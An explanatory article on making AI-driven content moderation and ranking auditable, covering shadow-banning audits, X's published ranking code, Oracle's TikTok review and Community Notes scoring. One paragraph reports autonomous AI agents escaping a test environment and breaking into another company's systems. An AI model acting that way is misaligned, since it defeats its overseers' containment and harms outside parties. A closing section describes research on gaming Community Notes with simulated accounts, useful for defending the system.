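# Making AI systems that control information transparent, accountable and hard to manipulate

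## What has to be shown, to whom, and against whom

Information control means deciding at scale what people see, what they find and which answers they get. The operator, meaning the company or state body that runs the system and can change it, does this by removing, ranking or labelling posts, or by answering questions. Information control includes both lawful moderation and state censorship. A platform that deletes images of child abuse and a ministry that deletes images of a protest may run much the same software. AI systems now make a large share of these decisions. Outsiders, meaning users, researchers, auditors, regulators and anyone else who checks a system without controlling it, mostly see the result but not the reason. They need to establish what an operator did before they can argue usefully about whether it acted rightly.

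### One post on its way to its readers

Suppose a woman in a river town posts a photo of a crack in the dam upstream and writes that the council has known about it since March. To reach her neighbours, the post must pass through an information pipeline, the chain of steps from a post to what a person sees. The post can drop out at nearly every step while her own screen looks normal.

It can happen at upload. The platform accepts the post and displays it on her profile, but only she can see it. Risius and Blasiak call this a ghost ban in their classification, which *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) reports.

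Next, software reduces the photo to a short fingerprint and checks it against a blocklist of forbidden images. The entries are strings of digits, so a person reading the list couldn't tell an extra entry for the dam photo from the others.

Then a classifier, a model trained on past moderation decisions, estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. Say the dam photo scores 0.72 as a "harmful rumour". This platform removes posts that score above 0.95 and notifies their authors. If a post scores below that but above some lower threshold, the platform leaves it up and shows it to fewer people. Platforms typically demote borderline posts without telling either author or viewer, according to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), which reports two randomized trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor.

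A recommender system now orders each user's feed, usually by predicting how they will respond to each item. A modest ranking penalty moves the photo below the point where people stop scrolling (Risius and Blasiak call this downtiering). The platform can also drop the post from search results or keep "dam crack" out of the autocomplete suggestions.

Finally, a neighbour asks a chatbot whether the dam is safe. The chatbot's software searches for sources and retrieves a few, and the model writes an answer under its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator supplies before any user writes. The answer may omit the photo because it is missing from the index, because the model left it out after the software retrieved it, or because the system prompt rules out the subject. The woman does not even have a view count to look at. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*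 (2026) lists the records that would help tell these cases apart, including serving logs, the system prompts in force and the stores from which the software retrieves. The company that deploys the chatbot holds these records, while a regulator who investigates afterwards typically starts with inputs and outputs.

Users call it shadow banning when a platform reduces someone's visibility without notice. The legal scholar Paddy Leerssen, cited in *Great Disappearance Acts* (2026), uses the term for sanctions that the people affected cannot detect, which makes the accusation hard to test. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a US survey in which 44% of users who diagnosed their own shadow ban did so from a drop in engagement. That is weak evidence, as the paper's own audit shows. Ibrahim and Girmay recorded the views of 2,753 videos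 from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026. When they pooled all 556,946 readings, one side of a contested topic seemed to get less reach (p < 10<sup>-140</sup>), but this analysis counted successive readings of the same video as independent observations. The gap disappeared when they compared accounts instead. The side that looked suppressed also had the larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic.

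Their result rules out moderate or large suppression of one side in a hand-picked sample, but not the demotion of a single post, such as the dam photo. They write that only the platform's own logs could separate the ranking's effects from the audience's.

### Five questions

Four terms are often confused in this debate. Transparency means that the operator discloses information such as rules, code or instructions. Audit access means that an outsider can test or inspect the system. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. Tamper resistance makes a system hard to change, which is different from tamper evidence, where nobody can hide a change. An operator can offer any of these without the others. For example, a platform may publish all its rules but not let anyone check its decisions against them.

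*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017), a law-review article that much later work builds on, argued that even complete transparency leaves gaps. Reading the source code and the input data does not establish that the operator used that code to produce a particular result. Search engines and feeds also change so often that a disclosed rule may be obsolete before anyone has analysed it. The article proposed a baseline called procedural regularity, under which the operator applies the same rule to everyone, fixes and records the rule before knowing whom it will affect, and can reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs. If the rule calls for a random draw, no interested party controls the draw.

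For systems that control information, the demand breaks down into five questions:

1. Which rules and which model apply?
2. Is the disclosed system the one that is running?
3. Does it treat everyone alike, whether or not an auditor is looking?
4. Can anyone change it unseen?
5. Who must answer for it?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. Published ranking code may differ from the code in service, as researchers found at X. A system may run exactly the disclosed software and still behave differently under test. Volkswagen wrote engine software that defeated emissions tests this way. And a system that passes every test in January may have a new rule in February. Logs alone cannot prove whether the rules changed, because a log is an ordinary file that someone with enough access can rewrite to show events that never happened.

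A recent case outside information control is instructive about who must answer. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's law on frontier AI defines reportable incidents so narrowly that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

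### Four manipulators

The operator is the most powerful potential manipulator, since it controls the whole pipeline and writes the documentation. It might bury the dam photo because the council buys advertising. An employee might do the same against company policy by editing one threshold or one line of a system prompt. A government can order the operator to bury the photo and may forbid it to mention the order. An outside campaign has no access to the system, so it works through the inputs. For example, a thousand accounts might report the photo as abuse, or a network of websites might publish articles stating that the dam is sound, so that chatbots retrieve them.

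A safeguard against one of these four adversaries often does nothing against the others. Requiring two engineers to approve every change hinders a lone employee, but management can instruct both engineers, and a government can instruct management. A public record of every rule change would expose any of these three if they altered a rule, but it would not expose the campaign with a thousand accounts, which doesn't alter any rules.

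Some defences against one manipulator help another. Randomness makes a decision rule harder to game from outside, but as Kroll and colleagues point out, a corrupt decision-maker can rerun the draw until it gives the outcome he wants, and that outcome will look consistent with the rule. Bot detection has a similar side effect, because filters that detect fake accounts also detect the ones auditors use. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an audit with automated accounts at a time when platforms were acting more aggressively against coordinated influence campaigns. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and fifteen more afterwards, and in Italy the bans came so fast that the audit could not run. A badly configured proxy server, which placed some accounts in the wrong country, may have triggered the bans.

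### How much an outsider may inspect

With black-box access, an outsider can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the outsider inspect the model's weights and internal computation, and retrain it experimentally. Grey-box access is anything in between. These terms come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. The paper argues in detail that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit of modern AI systems. Kroll and colleagues had already described black-box evaluation as the least powerful of the available ways to verify what software does.

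An auditor with black-box access, who can only query the system, can find failures but cannot establish that there are none, because the system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. If the chatbot gives no answer about the dam, the auditor also cannot tell whether an input filter, an output filter or the model itself was responsible. An operator that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions and leave the flaw in place. Asking the model why it answered as it did is little help, since the explanations language models give tend not to match how they reached the answer.

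Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user, to illustrate what inspecting a model's internals adds. If a model does not pander, sample conversations can show only that no example turned up. If no classifier could work out from the model's internal state whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that the model does not pander to users' stated politics. They concede that such methods are still imperfect. When Google lobbied over the draft EU AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify a system than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

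Goyal and colleagues have since tested the disagreement experimentally and found that the answer depends on what the auditor wants to know. In one task, the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor also had enough computing power, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. When the auditor's detector was given only the final yes or no, it scored about 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and neither more data nor more computing power helped. Detection improved by 0.08 on average when the detector was given the model's raw score, and improved further with access to internal layers.

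So an outsider with plenty of queries can measure whether a system treats two groups alike, but only if the operator returns honest answers, and the answers alone may not show whether they are honest. The models in these two tasks were tiny, with five input values each, and a better detector might do better with the same access, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for a national news feed. White-box access has limits too. In a third task, detectors that read the internals of large language models scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on unfamiliar types.

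White-box access also doesn't show an auditor whether the copy of a model they inspect is the one serving the public. Showing this requires outside-the-box evidence about deployment, or attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a statement of the software it is running. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access to the leading AI systems is often black-box only and remains at the developer's discretion.

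### What disclosure costs

Operators have reasons to refuse, some of them good. The most awkward is gaming. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a tax agency. Once people know which entries on a return suggest fraud, cheats change those entries and the signs stop working. Similarly, if the platform with the dam photo announced that it demotes any link that twenty new accounts share within an hour, a campaign would use nineteen accounts to avoid the demotion. Trade secrets are another reason. So is privacy, because the records that would explain a ranking show what individual users read and clicked. Even black-box access carries some risk, because people have used it to extract training data and build imitations of a model.

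In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA lists security and privacy among the main risks of such access. It adds that an operator may sue researchers for breaking its terms of service, and commenters had proposed a legal safe harbour. NTIA also notes that the access researchers need depends on their question, and that inputs and outputs may be enough to study discrimination.

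The risk of disclosure depends largely on who receives the material. The woman with the photo needs to be told what happened to her post, which reveals little. An auditor may need the ranking code and the logs, which can be shared through established methods without being published. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that run an auditor's tests without releasing the weights, and secure rooms on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities under comparable arrangements. Financial auditing offers models for confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest. These arrangements protect the secret fairly well, but the public still has to take the auditor's word.

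### Fixing a secret without publishing it

Cryptography offers a partial way out. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. It is quick to compute and, for practical purposes, impossible to run backwards, and a small change in the file yields a completely different string. With the widely used function SHA-256, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end, they begin ef537f25. (Photo blocklists generally rely on a looser kind of hash that survives resizing.)

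A commitment uses a hash to pin down a secret. Suppose the platform's rule is "demote posts that score above 0.80". If it published the plain hash of that sentence, anyone could hash the same sentence with every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and see which one matched. So the platform first attaches a long random string, the opening key:

commitment = hash(opening key + rule)

The platform publishes the commitment on 1 March and keeps the rule and the key secret. In June the woman takes the platform to court. The platform gives the judge the rule and the key, and the judge recomputes the hash. If it matches the published commitment, that proves the rule existed on 1 March in exactly this wording. If someone lowered the threshold to 0.70 in May to catch her photo, the platform cannot pass off the new rule as the old one.

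The platform can still show the judge the old rule after applying the new one, because the commitment fixes the rule's text but doesn't show which rule was running. To catch the substitution, the judge also needs a reliable record that the photo scored 0.72 and that the platform demoted it, since the rule of 1 March did not allow demotion at that score. Kroll and colleagues therefore combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that the operator applied the committed rule correctly without revealing the rule or the user's data.

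All this concerns whether the operator followed its rule. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than the code. If years of complaints from the council's friends had trained the classifier to score pictures like the dam photo at 0.90, the photo would still exceed a threshold of 0.80 that was fixed in March and applied to everyone.

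## Reading the source code: X's public release and Oracle's review of TikTok

An operator can show outsiders its rules by publishing its source code. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published code for parts of its recommender system, in a series of releases that began in 2023. In the United States, one company, Oracle, inspects TikTok's code, and the public doesn't see it.

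### The releases of 2023 and 2025

Twitter published substantial parts of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk, its owner, wrote that any interested person could now "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". He also said that the company would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours and add substantial improvements to the public copy. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, count only two substantive updates to that copy since then, in July 2023 and September 2025.

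The gaps were obvious from the start. Key parameters, feature sets and model weights were absent or abstracted, as CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* pointed out, and so was the data. One README file did contain numbers. By that file, as Bekavac and Mayer report it, one reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 likes if the author of the post then engaged with it. (CSMaP gives the first figure as 27 retweets. Since a retweet was worth two likes, both versions can't be right.)

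X released its September 2025 update as a single commit (one saved set of changes) with 65,319 new lines. The update introduced Grok, X's large language model, to label posts. X could then use those labels for both moderation and ranking.

### Walking back from the feed

Bekavac and Mayer audited this 2025 version, a kind of audit that had rarely been done. They cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study, of mobile news apps, had read source code.

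X's repository runs to about 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services. Reading it from top to bottom is unrealistic, and even a complete reading would miss the settings and prompts that X keeps elsewhere. So the auditors started from the finished feed and worked backwards:

1. They listed the components that X itself describes as live or recently changed, such as the Grok integration.
2. They entered the code at the point where it assembles the feed, and followed the wiring to each of those components.
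3. They checked whether the feed that X serves can reach the component at all, and set it aside if not.
4. They traced every signal the component uses to its origin, until the trail either ended inside the repository or led out of it.
5. They graded the component and recorded each missing origin as a "dead-end".

The auditors used Anthropic's Claude models to locate definitions and trace references across files, then verified every claim themselves against one frozen version of the code, commit c54bec0.

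Their grades measure how much an outsider can learn from the release:

| Class | What an outsider can read | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and the values it uses | The formula that scales an account's reputation to between 0 and 100 |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The discount on posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
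| III, interface only | The request to an outside service and the signals that come back | The component that attaches Grok's labels |
| IV, opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

The check in step 3 mattered a great deal because X had rebuilt the For You feed in 2025 but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. By the auditors' count, those files contain 36 references to parameters that are no longer defined anywhere in the code. X had published all of these parameters, with their names and default values, in July 2023, and the 2025 feed does not use the code that reads them, but the missing definitions make them look like withheld secrets. They include filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses. A journalist who found those filters could easily report, based on this unused code, that X was suppressing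 its rivals.

The check has a weakness, which the auditors acknowledge. They followed the wiring in the published files, and X's servers may be wired differently.

The remaining 13 dead-ends were in code that the feed does reach. Four concern scoring: the main ranking model (Navi), an alternative model (Phoenix), the services that compute how well a post matches a viewer's interests, and the settings behind the reputation score. Three concern Grok, where the release lacks the prompts and model, the full definitions of the labels, and the identifiers of its topic categories. Four are lists or products that X maintains elsewhere: the table of evergreen posts, an index of evergreen videos, the source of the gold, grey and legacy verification badges, and a video product that supplies part of the feed. The last two are settings: the values of the 30 ranking weights and the switches that turn components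 on or off.

### A paying user's reply

Bekavac and Mayer follow one post through the pipeline to see how much this leaves readable. A user who pays for X's blue checkmark writes a reply. When someone who doesn't follow that user opens their feed, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts for it, including the reply.

| Step | What happens to the reply | What can be read | What cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
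| Retrieval | The software picks it up from one of about 35 sources outside the accounts the viewer follows | The sources and how the software merges them | Which sources are on, how much each supplies, and several external indexes |
| First filters | The software drops it if it is over 48 hours old, a duplicate or already seen | The complete rules | Nothing |
| Added information | The software attaches the author's paid status, a similarity score and, if switched on, Grok's labels | Which items it attaches | How outside services produce them |
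| Scoring | Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the software adds these up with weights and applies two discounts | The formula and the default discounts | The model, the weights, and the discounts X really uses |
| Later filters | Four filters can remove it if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence | What each filter does with a label | Whether the filters are on, and how Grok decides |
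| Assembly | The software places it among about twenty other modules, such as advertisements | The modules' positions | The product behind a video carousel |

The scoring step decides whether anyone sees the reply. In the published code the calculation is

score = (w<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>15</sub>p<sub>15</sub>) × 0.75 × 0.75

where each p is the predicted probability that the viewer will like the post, reply to it, repost it and so on, and each w is the weight X gives to that action. One factor of 0.75 applies because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and the other because the post is a reply. Since 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, the reply keeps a little over half its score. But 0.75 is only the default. X can override both factors while the system is running: at 1.0 each there would be no discount, and at 0.5 each the reply would keep a quarter.

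The repository doesn't reveal the weights X uses. It defines 30 weights, all of which default to 0.0. With those values every post would score zero, so X must be using others. The permitted ranges don't narrow them down, since 22 of the weights can be anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose Navi predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply for post A, and 4% and 3% for post B. If likes and replies both weigh 1, A ranks higher, scoring 0.11 to B's 0.07. If a reply weighs 27 times as much as a like, as in the 2023 README, B ranks higher, scoring 0.85 to A's 0.37. The same published formula can produce opposite rankings, and someone who has read all 615,000 lines can't tell which one X serves.

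The checkmark's effect on ranking has also become harder to determine. The code of March 2023 multiplied a paying author's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else, so anyone could work out the advantage. Those multipliers were gone by 2025. Paid status is now one of Navi's inputs, and it may raise a post's score, lower it or have no effect. Bekavac and Mayer suggest testing this directly by scoring matched posts with paid status switched on and off, but only someone with access to Navi can run the test. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly over the checkmark's design, but the decision did not concern ranking.

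### When a language model supplies the labels

If X has switched on the Grok layer, the layer attaches 13 items of information to each post, including flags for spam, gore and low quality, a "slop" score, topic tags and a political inclination. The published code receives Grok's judgements as inputs, and the release does not define "slop" or "spam".

A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer cite a "safety blocklist" of web addresses that includes nytimes.com, bbc.com and apnews.com. The list appears in files that a third party exported from a virtual machine used by Muse, Meta's AI agent.

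In 2023 Twitter had released the training code for an abuse classifier with eight named labels. It withheld the trained weights and the data, so outsiders couldn't run that one either. But a researcher with the company's permission could have examined the model and worked out how it separated abuse from ordinary rudeness. The model would also have given the same post the same result every time.

Neither method is easy to apply to Grok. X's software labels each post once and stores the label, and an auditor who gives Grok the same post again may get a different answer. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that even publishing Grok's prompts and weights would not make its decisions reproducible, and that auditors will also need the stored labels. Their claim about reproducibility is slightly too strong in general, because an operator can make a language model produce the same output again by fixing the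 software, the hardware and the random choices. But an auditor would then need X's exact set-up, and X could hand over the stored labels much more easily.

The political label is an example of a feature whose presence in the code reveals little about its use. Its values include left, right and neutral. A programmer's comment beside it reads "does not affect the recommendations", and the published code is consistent with that, since no filter, discount or model input uses the label. However, the software can count how many left, right and neutral posts it served for each request and log the counts with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default, and outsiders don't know whether X has turned it on.

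Such a log, kept over months, would record one person's political reading, which is close to a category of data that EU law specially protects. The code doesn't show whether X uses the counts for advertising or to train other models. A small change could also turn the label from a statistic into a ranking factor, and a reader of the September 2025 copy could not detect it.

Bekavac and Mayer ask for four artefacts that would close many of these gaps:

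- **Model cards for the language-model components**, with Grok's prompt templates, its training objectives and its accuracy on each label. Auditors could then study how Grok labels posts without having its weights.
- **The parameter values in service**, including the variants that X tries out on different groups of users. These would settle the 30 weights and the on/off switches.
- **A reachability manifest**, which marks the code that the live product uses. It would spare auditors the detective work on leftovers from 2023.
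- **Releases in step with production**, so that an auditor can say on which dates a finding was true.

None of these requires X to publish anyone's personal data. X may well object that spammers would exploit the weights and prompts, and the auditors accept that such concerns limit what any platform will disclose. But they complain that outsiders can't judge whether a particular omission is justified. They treat the 13 dead-ends as a list of what researchers with a legal right to data could request.

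Code is also more useful alongside measurements of what users actually see. Twitter's own researchers found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. No one can tell from that result alone whether the skew comes from the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights or the paid badges, but someone who knows the code at least knows which of these to test.

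### The 2026 repository

On 20 January 2026, before the audit appeared, X published a rewritten system in a new repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse this version. Musk had announced it ten days earlier, promising to publish all the code that recommends organic posts and advertisements, with a new release every four weeks.

X released the code as a single commit with no development history. PPC Land (2026) found that it contained no weight values, trained model, training data or documentation of how X ranks advertisements. X described the published model as representative of the one it uses internally, apart from "specific scaling optimizations".

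John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code X released "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and argued that it gives a pretence of transparency because nobody can do real audit work with it. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. The release also omitted the engagement weights included in the 2023 version, which X said it had removed "for security reasons".

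The new design also leaves less to read in the code. Phoenix, which was switched off by default in the 2025 repository, now does the ranking. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from the Grok-1 model. X (2026) writes in the README that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. Phoenix uses the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares to predict the probability of 15 reactions to each candidate post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports.

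Phoenix scores each candidate post independently of the others in the batch, so an auditor with the real model and a viewer's history could recheck the score of a single post.

Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research thinks the redesign made X less transparent. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he argues that a preference no longer has to appear in the code. If angry posts attract more replies and the model learns to predict replies, it will favour angry posts without anyone writing a rule. He offers this as expert opinion, not a measurement of Phoenix, but the mechanism is plausible. Bekavac and Mayer's audit of the older system could find the multiplier for paying users because a programmer had written it into the code, but the same kind of audit would not reveal a preference the model had learned.

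On 15 May 2026, almost four months after the first release, X published a large update. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, counted 187 changed files and 18,263 added lines. The update included a module that places advertisements in the feed, a service called Grox that classifies posts as spam or as breaches of policy, and a small trained version of Phoenix with two layers. Outsiders could now run a demonstration from start to finish, but still couldn't run the system around it. The developer Björn Roberg tried to, and reports that the build files were missing, along with the module that holds the weights (Roberg, 2026, *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*). The code refers to more than sixty settings from that module by name.

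On 15 July, Musk went further and pledged to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to verify that the running system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

The release of 13 August filled the most criticised gap. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X published the parameters that weight the different signals, and that the codebase grew to between 10 and 15 times its previous size. X held back the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because it said spammers would learn to evade them. An unsigned guide to the code, *What's missing* (2026), lists more omissions, including Grox's prompts,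 the weights of the live Phoenix model, the advertising auction and several cutoffs that X replaced with the dummy value 9.99. The pseudonymous blogger Onyx Digital Intelligence (2026) quotes X's README, which describes the production model as larger than the published one. Neither source carries much authority, but anyone can check both against the repository.

If they are right, outsiders now have the weights in the scoring formula but not the model that produces the probabilities. They can work out how heavily X weights a reply relative to a like, which was impossible with the 2025 code, but they can't compute the score that a particular post received.

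X also said that outside researchers had independently trained and run Phoenix before the release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* that the researchers remain unnamed. Their test shows that the code works, but not that X's servers run it, and researchers who train Phoenix themselves end up with their own model rather than X's. The check that Musk promised in July, of the running system against the published code, is much harder. It would require access to the servers or a cryptographic proof that X had used the published ranker.

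The August release came with a page called Under the Hood, where users can download a file of the labels X has applied to their account or posts. Most of the possible labels concern adult content, spam, violence, impersonation and links to infected sites, and none concerns politics, according to Punto Informatico's *X spiega come funziona la visibilità dei post* (2026). The woman with the dam photo could use the page if she had posted at least ten times in the past month, her account was at least a year old, and X had drawn her at random for the pilot. She might then find a spam label, but she wouldn't learn why Grok considered the photo spam. There would be no label if Phoenix had simply predicted that few people would react to the photo.

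### Oracle's review of TikTok

TikTok's arrangement with Oracle was meant to address US officials' fear that the Chinese government could make ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, hand over Americans' data or change what they see. Publishing the code would not have reassured the officials, because ByteDance could have run different code. TikTok developed a plan called Project Texas, which it described publicly from 2022. Under the plan, Oracle would store US users' data, inspect the source code at secure sites, build the app from the inspected code and deliver it to the app stores.

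Having the firm that reads the code also build and host the software addresses the weakness in X's releases, because the firm can tell whether the code it read is the code that runs. But the amount of code TikTok uses makes reviewing it difficult. When TikTok challenged the law that required ByteDance to sell the app or leave the US, the Justice Department told the court in 2024 that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated it would take three years to review. That is over 3,000 times as much code as Bekavac and Mayer faced, and ByteDance's engineers kept changing it. The government rejected the plan as insufficient, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

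In January 2026, a joint venture took over TikTok's US operation. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. According to the venture's announcement, it will retrain the recommender system on US users' data inside Oracle's cloud and decide its own moderation policy. Oracle, as "trusted security partner", is to help continually review and validate the source code.

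On paper, Oracle has far deeper access than any reader of X's repository, but the public has only a description of the arrangement. The 2022 draft agreement became public through the court case and describes in some detail what TikTok once offered. The 2026 announcement is much shorter and came with neither source code nor any findings from Oracle's earlier reviews. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the code Oracle has read, whether it found anything, or whether anyone acted on what it found.

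Oracle is harder to trust as a reviewer because it owns part of the business it inspects, has a seat on its board and supplies its cloud service. US rules bar an accounting firm from auditing a company in which it holds shares, because an auditor with a stake in a client has a reason to overlook its faults.

How much Oracle's stake matters depends on who is suspected of manipulation. Oracle is probably motivated to catch a hidden change by ByteDance, since the discovery of one in code it had approved would threaten its investment and reputation. But if the joint venture's own managers decided to demote videos that upset a large advertiser, or gave in to quiet pressure from the US government, Oracle would be inspecting a decision made by a company it partly owns, and no outsider could repeat the inspection.

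## Community Notes: a ranking that outsiders can recompute

X has one ranking that outsiders can recompute from start to finish. Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, lets volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context. Other volunteers rate the notes, and software uses the ratings to calculate which notes every user sees under the post. X publishes both the code and the ratings, so anyone with a large enough computer can redo the calculation and compare the result with what X displays.

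In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the designers explain that many people did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. A majority vote would have let the side with more raters decide. The designers instead looked for notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, an approach researchers call bridging.

### From ratings to a score

A rater can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software models each rating as a sum:

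predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept is high for people who approve of most notes. The rater's factor and the note's factor represent viewpoint. Nobody labels raters as left or right. The software assigns similar factors to people who rate the same notes alike, and the resulting scale mostly matches political orientation. If a rater and a note have factors of the same sign, the product is positive and the model predicts approval from viewpoint alone. The note intercept is the approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains.

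X shows a note only if its intercept exceeds a threshold, which *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives as 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the basic rule also requires a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5.

The software finds the values by minimising the squared gap between actual and predicted ratings, plus a penalty of 0.15 times each squared intercept and 0.03 times each squared factor. The penalty pulls the values towards zero, so a note needs a fair amount of evidence to get a high intercept.

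Suppose two notes each have 100 ratings, 90 of them "helpful". Left-leaning raters have a factor of −0.6 and right-leaning raters +0.6. The overall mean and the average rater's intercept are both about 0.17, so together they contribute about 0.34 to a rating.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from left-leaning raters | 90 of 90 | 45 of 50 |
| "Helpful" from right-leaning raters | 0 of 10 | 45 of 50 |
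| Note factor | −0.75 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Above 0.40? | No | Yes |

The calculation amounts to drawing a straight line through the ratings, with the raters' factors along the horizontal axis. The line's slope is the note factor, and its height at the centre, minus 0.34, is the note intercept. For note A, the line falls from 1 on the left to 0 on the right, so its height at the centre is 0.5 and the intercept is 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16. For note B, the line is flat at 0.9, so the intercept is 0.9 − 0.34 = 0.56. The penalties then change the intercepts to 0.17 and 0.49.

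In practice, X applies the penalty more heavily to notes with few ratings. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team.

### Rerunning the calculation

X releases the ratings after a 48-hour delay. The file that Truong and colleagues downloaded in June 2025 held about 133 million ratings of 1.9 million notes by 1.15 million raters. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a rerun of the official code on the whole dataset as of 5 May 2026. One powerful computer is enough for this kind of work. Selvam and colleagues ran all their experiments in at most 100 hours on a single machine with 40 processor cores and a terabyte of memory.

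Anyone can refit the Community Notes model, which consists of intercepts and factors, from the published ratings, whereas X's feed depends on a model that X withholds. If an X employee hid a note that embarrassed an advertiser, the ratings would still give it an intercept above 0.40, and someone who reran the code a few days later would find that the note should be visible. Borderline notes would be weaker evidence, since the fitting procedure may stop at slightly different values on each run.

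But X also compiles the file of ratings. If it added ratings from accounts it had invented, the rerun would still match what X displays. Contributors could check the file for missing ratings of their own, but that wouldn't expose invented ones. Recomputation takes the ratings as given, so it can't establish that they came from separate, real people. X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, which makes fake accounts more expensive but not impossible.

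Publishing the ratings also puts raters' privacy at risk. The Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025) shows that a single entry gives the time of the rating to the millisecond, the reasons the rater ticked, and a 64-character code that stands for the rater and stays the same from one rating to the next. If someone mentions on X that they have just rated a certain note, a patient reader could match the time, find the code and see everything else that person has rated. By rerunning the software, the reader would also get that person's factor, which gives an estimate of their politics.

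Meta and TikTok have adopted the same approach without the openness. Meta's *Community Notes* page explains the process to would-be contributors in general terms. Selvam and colleagues report that Meta's version uses the same kind of scoring model, but Truong and colleagues write that neither company gives access to its data or algorithms. Meta has said that it publishes about 6% of its users' notes. Without the ratings, outsiders can't check that figure or find out why a particular note wasn't published.

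### Making opponents seem to agree

An attacker who wants a note to appear can't just bring more supporters. If 900 more left-leaning raters called note A helpful, its intercept would rise from 0.17 to only about 0.21, assuming everyone's factors stayed the same. The attacker needs accounts that the software has placed on opposite sides, based on how they have rated other notes.

Selvam and colleagues, at Stanford and X, tested whether someone could build such accounts. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, and the lead author had interned on the team. They added 100 simulated accounts to a copy of the public data and found that the accounts could occupy most of the range of viewpoints. For notes less than two weeks old, they then counted how many extra ratings each would need to cross the threshold.

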